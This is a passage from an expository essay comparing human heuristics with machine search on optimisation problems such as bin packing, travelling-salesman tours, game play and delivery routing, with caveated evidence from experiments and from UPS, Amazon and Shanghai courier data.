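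On sets of 5,000 random items, best fit used 3.98 per cent more bins than a proven minimum, and FunSearch's heuristic used 0.68 per cent more. On sets of 100,000 items, the figures were 3.79 and 0.03 per cent. But best fit is a general rule from the 1970s that nobody had tuned for this kind of random item, whereas FunSearch developed its heuristic on similar items. The fairest comparison would have been with a human expert who had the same training data and a few days to adapt a rule to it. In 2025 Kevin Sim, Quentin Renau and Emma Hart took heuristics that language models had written and tested them on a wider range of bin-packing problems. Most did not generalise well, and simple older rules were often more reliable.

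Later systems have faced a stronger human baseline in AHC039, a four-hour AtCoder contest from 2024. The task was to draw a fence that encloses as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. Wizwand's *Heuristic Competitive Programming on AtCoder Heuristic Contest 039* (2026) lists these scores:

| Program's author | Score |
|---|---|
| SimpleTES | 567,503 |
| TTT-Discover | 567,057 |
| Best person | 566,997 |
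| ShinkaEvolve | 558,026 |
| Second-best person | 557,212 |
| ALE-Agent | 550,647 |
| Fifth-best person | 549,746 |

SimpleTES leads the best person by only 0.09 per cent, and that person had four hours, while the AI systems worked on the problem long after the contest. Imajuku and colleagues note that contestants often improve their scores once a contest is over. This table therefore does not show that the systems are more inventive than people. However, SimpleTES got its score with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, so a long search can make up for a weaker model.

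AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, revises whole programs instead of short functions. Google DeepMind presented it in May 2025, after testing it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. For instance, it found a way to arrange 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The previous record was 592.

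AlphaEvolve also wrote a heuristic for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The task resembles bin packing with two limits, because each job needs both processor time and memory, and a machine that runs out of one cannot use what is left of the other. The new heuristic recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. This is a fairer comparison than the one with best fit, because the new heuristic was compared with one that professional engineers had developed for daily use and had a strong financial reason to improve.

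## Models of limited thinking and what more computation buys

People could often find a shorter tour or a more valuable selection if they thought for longer, but they could also spend that time on something else. Some psychologists therefore model human heuristics as a good use of limited time, memory and effort. If they are right, people fall short of the best possible solutions partly because these resources are limited, and a machine with more of them could outperform people on problems that neither can solve exactly.

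### Weighing the result against the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a brain B as the one that gives the highest expected value after subtracting the cost of using it:

h* = the h in H_B that maximises E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)]

H_B is the set of heuristics the brain can carry out, u(result) is how much the person values the result, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The cost depends on the time t, the mental resources ρ that the heuristic uses, and λ, the value of those resources in other uses.

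For example, suppose the shortest route for a delivery round is 100 km and each extra kilometre costs 50p. The driver can sketch a route in one minute that is 11 per cent too long, work for five minutes on one that is 5 per cent too long, or find the shortest in an hour. The total cost of planning and extra distance is:

| Situation | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time worth 20p a minute | £5.70 | £3.50 | £12.00 |
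| Time worth £3 a minute | £8.50 | £17.50 | £180.00 |
| Time worth 20p a minute, route driven 100 times | £550.20 | £251.00 | £12.00 |

A different procedure is best in each row. A machine that can compute with almost no time or effort should therefore often switch to a procedure that would waste a person's time, rather than just run a human heuristic for longer.

Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution, learning and development have already found good heuristics for most situations, and don't claim that people do this calculation themselves. Finding the best way to think about a decision is harder than making the decision, so people need heuristics for choosing heuristics, and some of their choices will be poor. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) uses the theory to explain why people seem error-prone to psychologists but impressively efficient to computer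 scientists. Limited resources force people to use heuristics that cause errors, but also to use those resources efficiently.

The theory gives little support to the shared-limit view. Even someone who used a human brain perfectly could choose only from H_B, which excludes any method that requires a person to remember a million distances.

### A rule for stopping

The theory also implies a stopping rule, which is to keep thinking only while the expected improvement is worth more than the cost. Suppose a person can draw quick tours of a map and keep the shortest. The gaps average 11 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). If X is the gap of the next tour and c is the cost of drawing it, the person should stop at the first tour with a gap of g or less, where

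E[max(g − X, 0)] = c.

The left side is the average improvement from one more tour, counting a tour that is no better as zero. If the effort of drawing a tour is equivalent to half a percentage point of distance, g is about 9.2 per cent, and the person needs about four tours on average. If the effort is a fiftieth of that, g falls to about 4.0 per cent and the search takes about 100 tours. Taking the first option that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, can therefore be the best policy, and the standard should be higher when each tour takes less effort.

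### Tests on planning

In 2022 a team that included Lieder and Griffiths published four online experiments on planning, with a total of 777 people. In the first, 95 people moved a cartoon spider through a web in three steps, and each stop hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Clicking on a stop revealed its value but required a three-second wait, so each click stood for one step of thought. People earned 4.9 points more per round than random clicking would have and 0.9 fewer than the best strategy with the same number of clicks. They therefore achieved about 84 per cent of the improvement possible with that many clicks.

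The next experiment varied where the large gains and losses were placed for each group. People tended to check the start of several paths when these were at the start, but usually followed one path to its end before looking at another when they were at the end. A model of optimal planning predicted people's clicks better than combinations of standard heuristics in seven of the eight settings across the four experiments. However, people preferred to look at stops in the order they would visit them, even when this had no advantage. The webs were also small, and the screen kept every revealed value in view, so the experiments did not test planning under the usual strain on memory.

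Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied 12.5 million games on the website Lichess. For each position, they estimated the benefit of thinking as the difference in winning chances between the move Stockfish chose after a deep search and the one it chose after looking one move ahead. In ten-minute games, players took about 6.7 seconds longer when this benefit was 40 percentage points than when it was zero. Stronger players adjusted their time more closely to the benefit, although the difference was modest. People therefore tend to think longer where it helps more, but they may still think too much or too little overall.

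van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, tested whether experts look further ahead. Their game resembles noughts and crosses, but players need four in a row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points, enough to score 63 per cent against their earlier selves. The researchers fitted a search model to each person's moves and attributed about 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns on the board. People's judgement of what those patterns were worth did not improve. Planning depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile app, although their judgement improved too, from a lower starting point.

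In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time they planned slightly deeper but did not play better. Given the margin of error, quadrupling the time could have improved their play by at most about 17 points. The model suggests that people overlooked more patterns in the slower games, which cancelled out the benefit of deeper planning.

These depths are estimates from a model that correctly predicted about 41 per cent of moves in games between people, not direct counts of what people considered. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* describes an expert model based on the same data that expands its search tree 636 times per move and looks about five moves ahead. The paper's main finding is that people new to a game rely on quicker and shallower simulation. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* reports that people adjusted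 their initial planning depth to the problem, from one step to eight. A chess program on an ordinary computer can examine millions of positions a second, far more than even the expert model's 636 expansions per move.

### Whether the costs can explain anything

In the stopping example, a person who stops at a gap of 9.2 per cent behaves as if the effort of trying each tour offsets half a percentage point of improvement, and one who continues until the gap is 4.0 per cent behaves as if it offsets a hundredth of a point. If researchers choose how much weight to give this effort after seeing the behaviour, they can call either person rational.

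Several commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's article raised this problem. The neuroscientist Wei Ji Ma and the economist Michael Woodford pointed out that there was no principled way to choose the limits, and that existing models assumed very different ones. Another commentary argued that claims about rationality need models with no free parameters, and that very few papers had tested such models. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, long-standing critics of such theories, objected that the approach predicts little about how people decide.

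Lieder and Griffiths replied that researchers must either support the limits they assume with independent evidence or test them. They agreed that identifying those limits is a major difficulty and described their approach as a method for developing models rather than a claim that people are rational. They also accepted that researchers might publish mostly the cases where the method works, though they had seen no evidence of this.

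Requiring independent evidence is a good answer only where researchers supply that evidence. Russek and colleagues measured the cost of time by how much losing seconds on the clock reduces a player's chances, and a simple model with this cost reproduced the broad pattern of thinking times. The spider experiments estimated a separate cost for each person, which is weaker evidence. But a change in cost alone would not explain why people looked at the near stops in one web and the far stops in another.

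The theory can also fail. In simple visual judgements, people collect more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires, and people solving knapsack puzzles kept searching after their moves had stopped helping. A defender could explain this by adding another motive, such as a wish to be sure, but critics object to this kind of adjustment. If people waste some of their time and effort, a machine can do better by using the same resources more efficiently, as well as by having more of them.

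### Diminishing returns from repeated attempts

The simplest way to spend more computation on a tour is to draw many tours and keep the shortest. With the normal distribution from the stopping example, the average gap of the best of N tours is 11 − 3m(N), where m(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The table compares this with two invented programs that draw better tours on average:

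| Source of tours | 1 tour | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick sketch (average 11%, standard deviation 3) | 11% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Better and varied (average 5%, standard deviation 1.2) | 5% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Better but repetitive (average 5%, standard deviation 0.5) | 5% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 3.4% |

The first tenfold increase in the number of quick sketches removes 4.6 percentage points, the next 2.9 and the next 2.2. The better and varied program is ahead at every number of attempts in the table, and it takes about 27 quick sketches to match one of its tours. The repetitive program starts as well as the varied one, but its tours are so alike that it falls behind the quick sketches by the hundredth attempt.

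The assumption that gaps are normally distributed fails near zero. For 10,000 sketches the formula gives a gap of −0.6 per cent, which is impossible because no tour can be shorter than the shortest one. A small map has a finite number of tours, so many attempts may find exactly the same best one. The assumed spread can also be wrong. WeChat players' tours of 24 cities had an average gap of 11.0 per cent. The best of about 139 tours averaged 0.3 per cent, while the formula predicts 3.1. The players' tours probably varied more than the example assumes, partly because some players were better than others.

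Neural networks that construct tours show a similar pattern. In 2019 Wouter Kool and colleagues published a network whose single tours of random 100-city maps were 4.5 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Taking the best of 1,280 tours reduced this excess to 2.3 per cent. A year later, a better training method called POMO reduced the excess for a single tour to about 1.1 per cent with nearly the same network design, so one tour from the newer network beat the best of 1,280 from the older one. Extra attempts still helped, reducing the excess to 0.5 per cent with 100 tours and 0.14 per cent with 800.

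The benefit of more computation depends heavily on the procedure, and redrawing the whole tour works badly on large maps. Suppose a map of 2,400 cities consists of 100 regions of 24 cities, and the mistakes in each region are independent. Good and bad regions mostly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the whole tour's gap from the optimum is only 0.3 percentage points, and the best of 1,000 complete tours is still about 10.0 per cent too long. Choosing the best of 1,000 partial tours in each region takes about the same amount of drawing and cuts the gap to about 1.3 per cent, plus any extra length where the regions join.

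### Playing strength per doubling

In games, researchers can measure the returns to computation in Elo points. In 1982 Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program Belle against each other, each searching one half-move deeper than the last. An extra half-move added roughly 200 points, with smaller gains at greater depths. It also took five or six times as much computation, so each doubling of computation added about 80 points.

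Andy Jones studied this more systematically in 2021 using Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board of hexagons. He trained many programs on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Until play was nearly perfect, ten times as much training computation added about 500 points, or 150 per doubling. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven, so it grew exponentially with board size, as the shared-limit view predicts. However, a program with twice its rival's computation could still win about two games in three.

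For Go, DeepMind reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 when it chose moves without search and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. At the speed DeepMind gave for its training games, five seconds allow about 20,000 simulated continuations, or about 14 doublings from a single one, so each doubling added about 150 points on average.

People can gain about as much from extra time. When Leela played without a rook, its performance rating was almost 600 points lower in slow games than in blitz. Over 60 moves, people had about 24 times as much thinking time in the slow games.

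| Player | What increased | Elo points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Belle, chess, 1982 | Search | about 80 |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go, 2017 | Search | about 150 |
| Jones's programs, Hex, 2021 | Training | about 150 |
| People against Leela, chess, recent games | Thinking time | about 130 |
| Volunteers, four in a row, 2023 | Time limit per move | No gain found |

The figures for AlphaGo Zero and for people against Leela are rough estimates. Different people played the slow and fast Leela games, and AlphaGo Zero's gain per doubling was probably larger at first than later. Modern chess programs gain fewer points from extra time when they play each other, because so many of their games end in draws.

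Machines have an advantage here because their computation can keep doubling. A program can have a thousand times the computation if somebody pays for the hardware, but a person who has two hours for a game cannot easily get 2,000 hours.

### Speed, memory, copies and judgement

"More computation" can mean several things, with different effects. A faster processor runs the same procedure in less time. But a machine a million times faster could take the Bellman–Held–Karp method from 24 cities to 42 only if it also had almost half a million times as much memory to store the best partial routes. There are about 96 million of these for 24 cities, which take up about 0.4 gigabytes at four bytes each, and about 45 trillion for 42 cities, which take up 180 terabytes.

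Parallel copies allow more attempts in the same time, but they help less if they all make the same mistakes. Better judgement improves every attempt. OpenAI's results on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, show the effects of both more attempts and better judgement. A version of its o1 model scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, near the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. The later o3 model scored 396 with 50. The contest problems have efficient exact solutions, so these results illustrate the value of training and repeated attempts but don't measure performance on NP-hard problems.

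Training can also replace search. Jones found that ten times as much training allowed a Hex program to reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team trained a network to imitate Stockfish's evaluations of chess positions. Without searching ahead, the network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, where ratings tend to be higher than FIDE ratings. Stockfish had searched to produce its evaluations, so much of the computation took place before the network played.

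Some recent systems for optimisation problems combine training and search. TTT-Discover, one of the programs that beat the best person's score on AtCoder's mackerel problem, keeps training its language model on the problem while it searches, so the model learns from its earlier attempts. Extra computation therefore improves the model as well as producing more attempts.

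## How much a small human error leaves to be gained

On ordinary plane maps, the average person's travelling salesman tour is about 6 to 11 per cent longer than the shortest one, so even a perfect machine could improve on it by no more than that. This is the most exact argument for the shared-limit view, and it does not depend on whether P and NP differ.

### The ceiling on tour length

If the shortest tour has length L* and a person's tour is a fraction g longer, the person's tour has length (1 + g)L*. A machine that finds the shortest tour saves gL*. As a share of the person's tour, this is

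g / (1 + g).

The players' tours that Yan and colleagues collected had an average gap of 6.2 per cent on ten-city maps, so a machine could shorten them by at most 5.8 per cent. In the experiment by Dry and colleagues, the gap levelled off near 11 per cent, which limits the saving to 9.9 per cent. When g is an average over many maps, the average saving is slightly lower than the formula gives. For example, if one tour is perfect and another is 22 per cent too long, the average gap is 11 per cent, but the possible savings are 0 and 18 per cent, which average 9 per cent.

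The ceiling holds only for the people, maps and measure used to calculate the gap. On the two-colour maps, where some links count double, the average gap was 20.7 per cent, so the ceiling is 17.1 per cent. For the best of the 101 people who drew tours of 30 to 90 cities, the gap was 2.4 per cent and the ceiling is 2.3 per cent.

### Speed, exact answers and rivals

A machine can also be faster or handle larger maps, and the limit on how much shorter a tour can get does not restrict either advantage. At about 1.7 seconds per city, a person would need 20 days without rest to draw a tour of a million cities, or 57 days if the time grows as n ln n. Both figures are extrapolations from maps of at most 120 cities, and a person would probably give up or lose track long before the end.

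Some problems reward only an exact answer, so a small average error can still leave much to be gained. In the knapsack experiment by Murawski and Bossaerts, a perfect machine would have added 2.7 per cent to the average value of people's selections, but it would have found the best selection 2.7 times as often as people did.

In a contest, a small advantage over a rival can decide the result. Suppose two haulage firms bid for the same contracts, the lower bid wins, and better routes make one firm's costs 1 per cent lower than the other's. If both bid exactly what the work costs them, the cheaper firm wins every contract. If each bid also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, the cheaper firm wins about 64 per cent of them. But most of its gain is business taken from the rival, and the distance saved is still small.

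### When small losses multiply

Losses multiply when each step works on the output of the step before and wastes a fixed share of it. Suppose a production line has 20 stages, and each uses 5 per cent more input than the best possible process would. The line then needs

1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

times as much raw material as necessary. Perfecting one stage saves less than 5 per cent of the material, but perfecting all 20 saves 62 per cent.

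When steps are independent, their losses add up but don't compound. If 20 vans each drive a route that is 5 per cent too long, the fleet's total distance is also 5 per cent too long. Delivery planning consists mostly of independent steps, but some depend on each other, since a planner assigns parcels to vans before ordering each van's stops. If each of these two steps adds 5 per cent, the total is 10.25 per cent, barely more than the 10 per cent from simple addition. A later step can also make up for an earlier mistake, for example when a driver hands some parcels to a colleague. A factor of 2.65 requires a long chain of dependent steps with errors that can't be corrected later.

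### What UPS saved with routing software

A small percentage improvement can still be worth a lot of money. Fortune's *The shortest distance between two points* (2014) reports that driving one mile less per driver per day would save the delivery company UPS up to $50 million a year. UPS began to introduce ORION, a routing program, in 2012. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes how ORION plans the order of stops for 55,000 drivers in the United States, each with about 140 to 160 stops a day. An exact method took too long, so ORION uses local search, which improves a route by small changes, as 2-opt does.

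ORION cost more than $295 million, and UPS expected it to save $300–400 million a year. Before tax, those savings equal 0.5 to 0.7 per cent of the company's 2015 revenue of $58 billion, but 6 to 8 per cent of its net profit. INFORMS, a professional society for researchers of such planning problems, reports that ORION had saved more than $320 million by December 2015.

FreightWaves' *UPS' ORION software doesn't defy the law of physics* puts the reduction at 6 to 8 miles per route per day, or 100 million miles a year in total. At $50 million a mile, this matches the expected savings exactly. But the figures all seem to come from UPS, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. FreightWaves qualifies the efficiencies with "at least as they are described by UPS", and nobody outside the company appears to have published an audit.

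Even if the savings are accurate, they do not measure how well people can plan a route. Before ORION, engineers arranged the streets of each district into a "base route" that stayed in use for two years or more. UPS taught drivers to follow it roughly and adjust it themselves, because not every street had a delivery every day and some parcels had deadlines. ORION replaced these adjusted base routes, and a skilled person with a map of the day's stops and enough time might have saved some of the same miles.

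Holland and colleagues estimate that one unproductive minute per driver per day costs UPS $15 million a year. At the speed of the laboratory volunteers, drawing a tour of 150 stops would take about 4.4 minutes, which would cost about $66 million a year across the fleet. Fortune reported that ORION takes about three seconds per route. UPS later announced in a press release that ORION would also recalculate routes during the day as traffic and orders changed. A driver could hardly replan a hundred remaining stops at the roadside, so some of ORION's advantage comes from replanning more often.

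### Amazon's drivers and the shortest routes

Routes from Amazon allow a more direct comparison with the best possible answer. For a research contest in 2021, Amazon and MIT released thousands of routes that Amazon's drivers had followed in 2018. Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, examined 1,107 routes that Amazon rated as high quality and that had no failed deliveries. The drivers' routes had an average estimated travel time of 12,250 seconds, which was 12.9 per cent, or about 23 minutes, longer than the average of 10,853 seconds for the fastest possible routes. The researchers' program, running on a laptop, found the fastest route in all 1,107 cases, taking 20 seconds for each.

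Taken at face value, these figures give a ceiling of 11.4 per cent, but some of the 12.9 per cent may come from Amazon's software. Amazon gave the drivers computed routes, which they adjusted on the way, and it did not release the computed versions. Amazon said that drivers know things that are missing from its models, such as which roads are hard to navigate, where they can park and which stops they can serve together.

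One such constraint is visible in the data. Amazon divides its delivery areas into small zones, and drivers tend to finish one zone before they start the next. This could save time that the travel estimates leave out, for instance by making parcels easier to find in the van. Cook and colleagues calculated that visiting the stops zone by zone makes the fastest route 3.5 per cent longer. This accounts for about 27 per cent of the difference between the drivers' routes and the fastest ones.

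Delivery deadlines probably explain little of the rest. The drivers missed 647 deadlines, only slightly fewer than the 667 to 695 missed by a program that kept to the zones but ignored deadlines. A version of the program that took deadlines into account missed none. The remaining difference could be due to parking, road conditions, Amazon's software or drivers' mistakes, and the data aren't enough to separate these causes.

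*An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) shows that the drivers' departures from the fastest route follow a pattern. Its model learned from past routes how strongly drivers prefer to stay within groups of neighbouring zones. The predicted routes crossed between the larger groups 24 to 32 per cent more often than the drivers did when the model left out this preference, and at most 4 per cent less often when it was included. But the pattern could come from useful knowledge, habit or the routes that Amazon's software suggested, so predicting it does not show that it saves time.

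*A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) objects that the contest rewarded programs for copying drivers and ignored the total cost of a route. In its example, a planned route resembles Amazon's and keeps the zones together, but takes 174.5 minutes instead of 177. This saves 1.4 per cent, far less than the ceiling of 11.4 per cent, though one route may not be typical.

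### Measuring the wrong thing

A gap can be misleading if it leaves out part of what the driver is trying to achieve. Suppose a driver takes a 60 km route and a program finds one of 54 km, so the driver's route is 11 per cent longer. At 30 km an hour, the routes take 120 and 108 minutes. If the program's route requires 20 extra minutes to find parking, it takes 128 minutes and the driver's is better. If the best route takes 115 minutes with parking included, the driver's gap is 4.3 per cent, and the program would have to account for parking to close it.

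The gap can also understate the room for improvement. A driver who takes the shortest route by distance has a gap of zero on that measure, but may spend half an hour in traffic that a slightly longer route would have avoided.

### Whether couriers in Shanghai made mistakes

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, argue that couriers often choose worse routes than a program would. They studied 54,390 routes of 3 to 19 stops in Shanghai, trained a model to predict travel times, and computed the fastest order of stops. Couriers chose the computed next stop 47 per cent of the time. The median route had a predicted time 54 per cent longer than the computed one, and about 6 per cent of routes were at least as fast as the computed one. The median excess was 80 per cent for longer routes and 29 per cent for shorter ones.

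The couriers seemed to prefer nearby stops, even when going further first would have made the whole route faster. They do not appear to have been avoiding traffic that the model missed, because that should have made their trips faster than the model predicted. The median route took 51 per cent longer than predicted for the order the courier chose, and couriers who departed further from the computed route did not beat the predictions more often.

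This is good evidence against traffic as the explanation, but couriers may have had other reasons. The data do not include details of the customers or parcels, so the researchers could not tell whether a courier had waited until an office opened or delivered a heavy parcel first. They also did not know what navigation software the couriers used.

The predicted times for the computed routes are probably too low as well. A program that picks the order with the lowest predicted time tends to choose links whose times the model has underestimated. The model explained only about 60 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of speed on new trips, so it made many such errors.

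Laboratory results also suggest that poor route-finding does not explain most of the 54 per cent. People's quick tours of 10 to 19 cities were 6 to 10 per cent longer than the shortest route, and even a misleading map raised the excess for ten cities to only about 21 per cent. The couriers probably made some mistakes, but the room for improvement is likely much smaller than the 35 per cent the ceiling formula gives.

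### When planners and packers override the software

People also change plans before anyone carries them out. *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a Canadian forestry company that has about 110 log trucks. The company's planners routinely adjusted the software's plans to fit unwritten rules, for example that certain trucks could not visit a certain patch of forest, or that some mills took no deliveries after a certain hour. A plan that breaks such a rule may look cheaper than the planners' version but is unusable.

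The planners can also make a plan worse when they edit it, because they work under time pressure and change one part without recalculating the whole. The researchers did not measure how much worse the edits made the plans, since the company's records did not separate edits based on unwritten rules from reactions to breakdowns and closed roads. Instead, they simulated the edits by taking five rules the planners had described and applying them to 192 weekly plans.

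A program that learned from these simulated edits produced plans that obeyed all five rules in every test week. Their costs differed by 1.64 per cent on average from those of plans made by a program that knew the rules in advance. If this also works with real edits, human planners' knowledge of such rules would give them only a temporary advantage over machines. But real edits are less consistent, so the rules may be harder to learn from them.

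*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* provides stronger evidence, from a randomised experiment in the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba. Software chose a box for each order, but workers sometimes switched to a larger one. The researchers trained a program to predict these switches and change the recommended box in advance. For the packages it targeted, the new program cut the share of switches from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent and the average packing time by 4.5 per cent. The original software had therefore made workers' tasks harder than necessary.

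People sometimes override a program without knowing better. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul conclude from a review of earlier research that ignoring a program's advice generally lowers performance. Radiologists who changed the order of their assigned cases, for example, became less productive. However, staff who stocked vending machines did no worse when they ignored recommendations. *Algorithm Aversion* reports that ride-hailing drivers were less likely to follow a program's advice on where to go when it conflicted with their own experience or with what other drivers were doing. Other drivers may know something useful, but copying them can also spread a mistake.

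### Ceilings for different problems

The table gives the largest possible gain over each human result. The figures for Amazon and Shanghai are valid only if estimated travel time is all that matters, which is doubtful in both cases.

| Problem | Measured human gap | Measure | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane map, 10 cities | 6.2% | Tour length | 5.8% shorter |
| Plane map, more than 70 cities | About 11% | Tour length | 9.9% shorter |
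| Plane maps of 30 to 90 cities, best of 101 people | 2.4% | Tour length | 2.3% shorter |
| Two-colour map, 50 cities | 20.7% | Length, with some links doubled | 17.1% shorter |
| Ten cities, misleading map | About 21% | Travel time | About 17% shorter |
| Knapsack, 10 or 12 items | 2.6% | Value of the selection | 2.7% more value |
| Knapsack, 10 or 12 items | Missed in 62.6% of attempts | Finding the best selection | 62.6 percentage points |
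| Satisfiability, 5 variables | 13% wrong | Yes-or-no answers | 13 percentage points |
| Amazon van routes | 12.9% | Estimated travel time | 11.4% shorter |
| Shanghai courier routes | 54% (median) | Predicted travel time | 35% shorter |
| Chess and Go | Unknown | Results against perfect play | Unknown |
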